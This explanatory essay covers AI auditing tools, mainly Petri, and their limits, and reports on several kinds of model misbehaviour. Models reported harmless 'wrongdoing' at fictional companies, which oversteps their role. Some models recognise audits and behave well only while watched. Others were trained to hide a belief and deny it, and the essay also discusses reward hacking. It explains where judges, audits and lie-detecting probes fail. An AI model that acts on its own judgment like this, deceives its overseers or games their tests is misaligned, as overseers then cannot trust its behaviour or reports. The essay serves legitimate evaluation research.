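Audit tools test how a model tends to behave, whereas filters judge one message or conversation at a time. Anthropic released an audit tool called Petri as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore. An AI auditor then talks to the model under test, playing the part of users and making up the results of any software the model tries to use. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Another AI model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, so researchers can find and read the worst transcripts.

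In one set of tests, Petri's auditor gave models jobs at fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among their files. Some models tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. This finding is useful whatever Petri's error rate, because a researcher can read the transcript and see what the model did. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the auditor may never have created the situation in which the model misbehaves.

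Anthropic said it made the release because "no single organization" could audit every way AI might fail. It described its first results as "both very provisional and extremely valuable". It warned that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases, and that relying on current AI models as auditors fundamentally limited the tests.

In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour among the leading models it tested, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. It also said that Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was in a test, which made comparisons harder.

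Anthropic later gave Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see the tool's results as neutral. Outsiders had good reason to want this, because Anthropic had been maintaining a test on which its own models competed with its rivals'. The company says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether audit scores match human judgment

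An AI judge makes large audits practical, but the scores depend on the quality of its judgment. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Anthropic conceded that the judges are often built on the same models that Petri is testing and may share their biases. In later tests, Anthropic had models from three companies judge each transcript.

Judges do not always agree. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three AI models score the same Petri audits and measured their agreement on a scale from 0 (what chance would produce) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was 0.75 for flattery, 0.69 for reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) and 0.63 for compliance with harmful requests. Two of the judges ranked the transcripts very similarly, and most of the disagreement came from the third. A developer could therefore get noticeably different results by choosing a different judge. Even close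 agreement would not prove the judges right, since they could all miss the same thing.

Comparisons with human ratings are rarer. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which studies flattery in Google's Gemini models without using Petri, checked an AI judge against human ratings of 73 responses. The judge raised no false alarms but missed three of the nine responses that people considered flattering. With only nine such cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The raters also had ties to the author.

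When the human raters scored severity from 1 to 5, the average agreement between two raters was only 0.21 on a scale similar to the one above. When people disagree this much, an AI judge cannot closely match their judgments.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on a multilingual testing exercise in which AI judges showed promise as a first check but still needed human oversight, especially for subtle harms. A developer that reads only the transcripts its AI judge gave high scores may never see the cases the judge missed.

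### Models that recognise a test

A clean audit is weaker evidence if the model knew it was in an audit. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that many capable models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which "risks overestimating safety". The size of the problem depends on how many faulty models recognise the test. If b is the share of models with a serious fault, and the TPR and FPR describe how often an audit flags faulty and sound models, then

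chance of a fault after a clean audit = b × (1 − TPR) / (b × (1 − TPR) + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR))

Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and an audit exposes 80% of these faults and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 5%. But if half of the models that would have been caught detect the test and behave well during it, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 13%. A positive finding is as convincing as before, because the audit still raises no false alarms.

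For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios to make them more believable and added a check that prompts the auditor to revise anything implausible. The two changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test. That figure covers only models that mention the test in their written reasoning. Anthropic had no firm evidence about models that might recognise a test without saying so.

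In making the tests more realistic, Anthropic had also made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models missed them altogether. A model that never notices an opportunity gets a good score, but that score is little evidence of what it would do if it noticed one.

Petri's conversations have also been easy to tell from real ones. In March 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported direct comparisons between audits and genuine transcripts. In tests for reward hacking, the audit looked more realistic 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditor had instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. The models' rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic audits had not noticeably understated the problem.

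Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs says Dish runs the model inside the same software that surrounds it in normal use, with its real instructions and tools. The auditor then invents less, and the model has fewer clues that it is in a test.

### Lie detectors for AI models

A model might behave well only when it is being watched, so researchers would like to check what it believes. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations from honest and dishonest answers, hoping it will recognise lying in new answers.

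In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested such detectors. They first told 31 models either to be honest or to lie about trivia the models knew. They then trained 13 versions of two related models to have a hidden behaviour or belief and deny it. One version believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when the user asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

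The table gives balanced accuracy, the accuracy a detector would have if half of the answers were lies. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | What it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model answers | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | The model's yes-or-no leanings on 50 other questions | 85% | 50% |

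The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary answers. If the Apollo probe still raised false alarms at that rate, a balanced accuracy of 52% would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies. A developer that relied on it would see almost no warnings about a model that lied whenever someone asked about its secret.

The probe still carried some information about which statements were lies. On the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where guessing scores 0.5, its score fell from 0.91 to 0.75. A better threshold might therefore catch some of the missed lies, but a developer could choose one only if it already had examples of the kind of lie it was looking for.

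A separate AI model that read the trained models' written reasoning did much better, at 82%. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly due to the experiment's design, because they kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model whose reasoning did not reveal it would be harder to catch.

Cooney and colleagues also rechecked a result from the 2025 paper on the Apollo probe, which had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. They found a mistake in how the published code set the threshold, and after they corrected it the figure fell to 73.2%. The original researchers were specialists, and presumably so were many of their readers, but finding the mistake took the code as well as expertise.

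Google DeepMind has also published disappointing results about a tool it had released. In 2024 it gave researchers a large set of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of features that people may be able to interpret. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported that detectors built on those features were worse than simple probes at recognising harmful requests that differed from the training examples. The team then made the method a lower priority. Outside researchers could keep using the published autoencoders and now had a better idea of their limits.

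Cooney and colleagues think a lie detector could plausibly be one of several tools in an audit, where even a weak signal could help researchers decide where to look. A more ambitious use would be to support a statement such as "this model does not have that goal" with 95% confidence, but they conclude that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". They released their detectors, test data and trained models anyway, so that others can try to improve on them.

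### Expert users and passed tests

Experts are somewhat better protected against these errors because they can test the tools themselves. A researcher who reads that a probe works only on models told to lie can try it on other models, as Cooney and colleagues did. A developer can try a filter on messages in Tamil before relying on it, but few lecturers could run an equivalent test on an essay detector.

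The history of Perspective is a reason not to rely too much on users' expertise to prevent misuse. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, and found that some researchers had used its toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility without acknowledging that these differ from toxicity. In a separate test on tweets by members of Congress, the score's F1 for incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective was free, fast and familiar, and researchers kept using it after its problems were known in their field.

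Experts also work for organisations that want particular answers. Waibl and colleagues describe filters as the basis of every safety claim that a company deploying a chatbot can make. The company usually chooses the tests, decides what counts as passing and profits if the product is released, while a missed fault may harm its customers or strangers. A skilled engineer can run the audit perfectly and still have no say over which results the company publishes. Transferring Petri to a nonprofit makes it more independent, but a developer can still run it privately and report only favourable scores.

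If Anthropic had used its audit tool Petri only internally and announced that Claude had passed, nobody outside the company could have repeated the test. By contrast, if OpenAI had withheld its 2023 text classifier, lecturers could not have used it to accuse students. The case for release is therefore stronger for audit tools than for essay detectors, even though both make serious errors.

Release does let less careful companies use the tool's reputation to promote their own models. A start-up could run Petri's standard scenarios once, get low scores and tell customers that its model had passed Anthropic's safety test. Petri has no pass mark, and Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the absolute numbers depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios. A customer could assess the start-up's claim only if the start-up published the version of Petri it used,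 the scenarios, the judge models and how often its model's output mentioned that it might be in a test.
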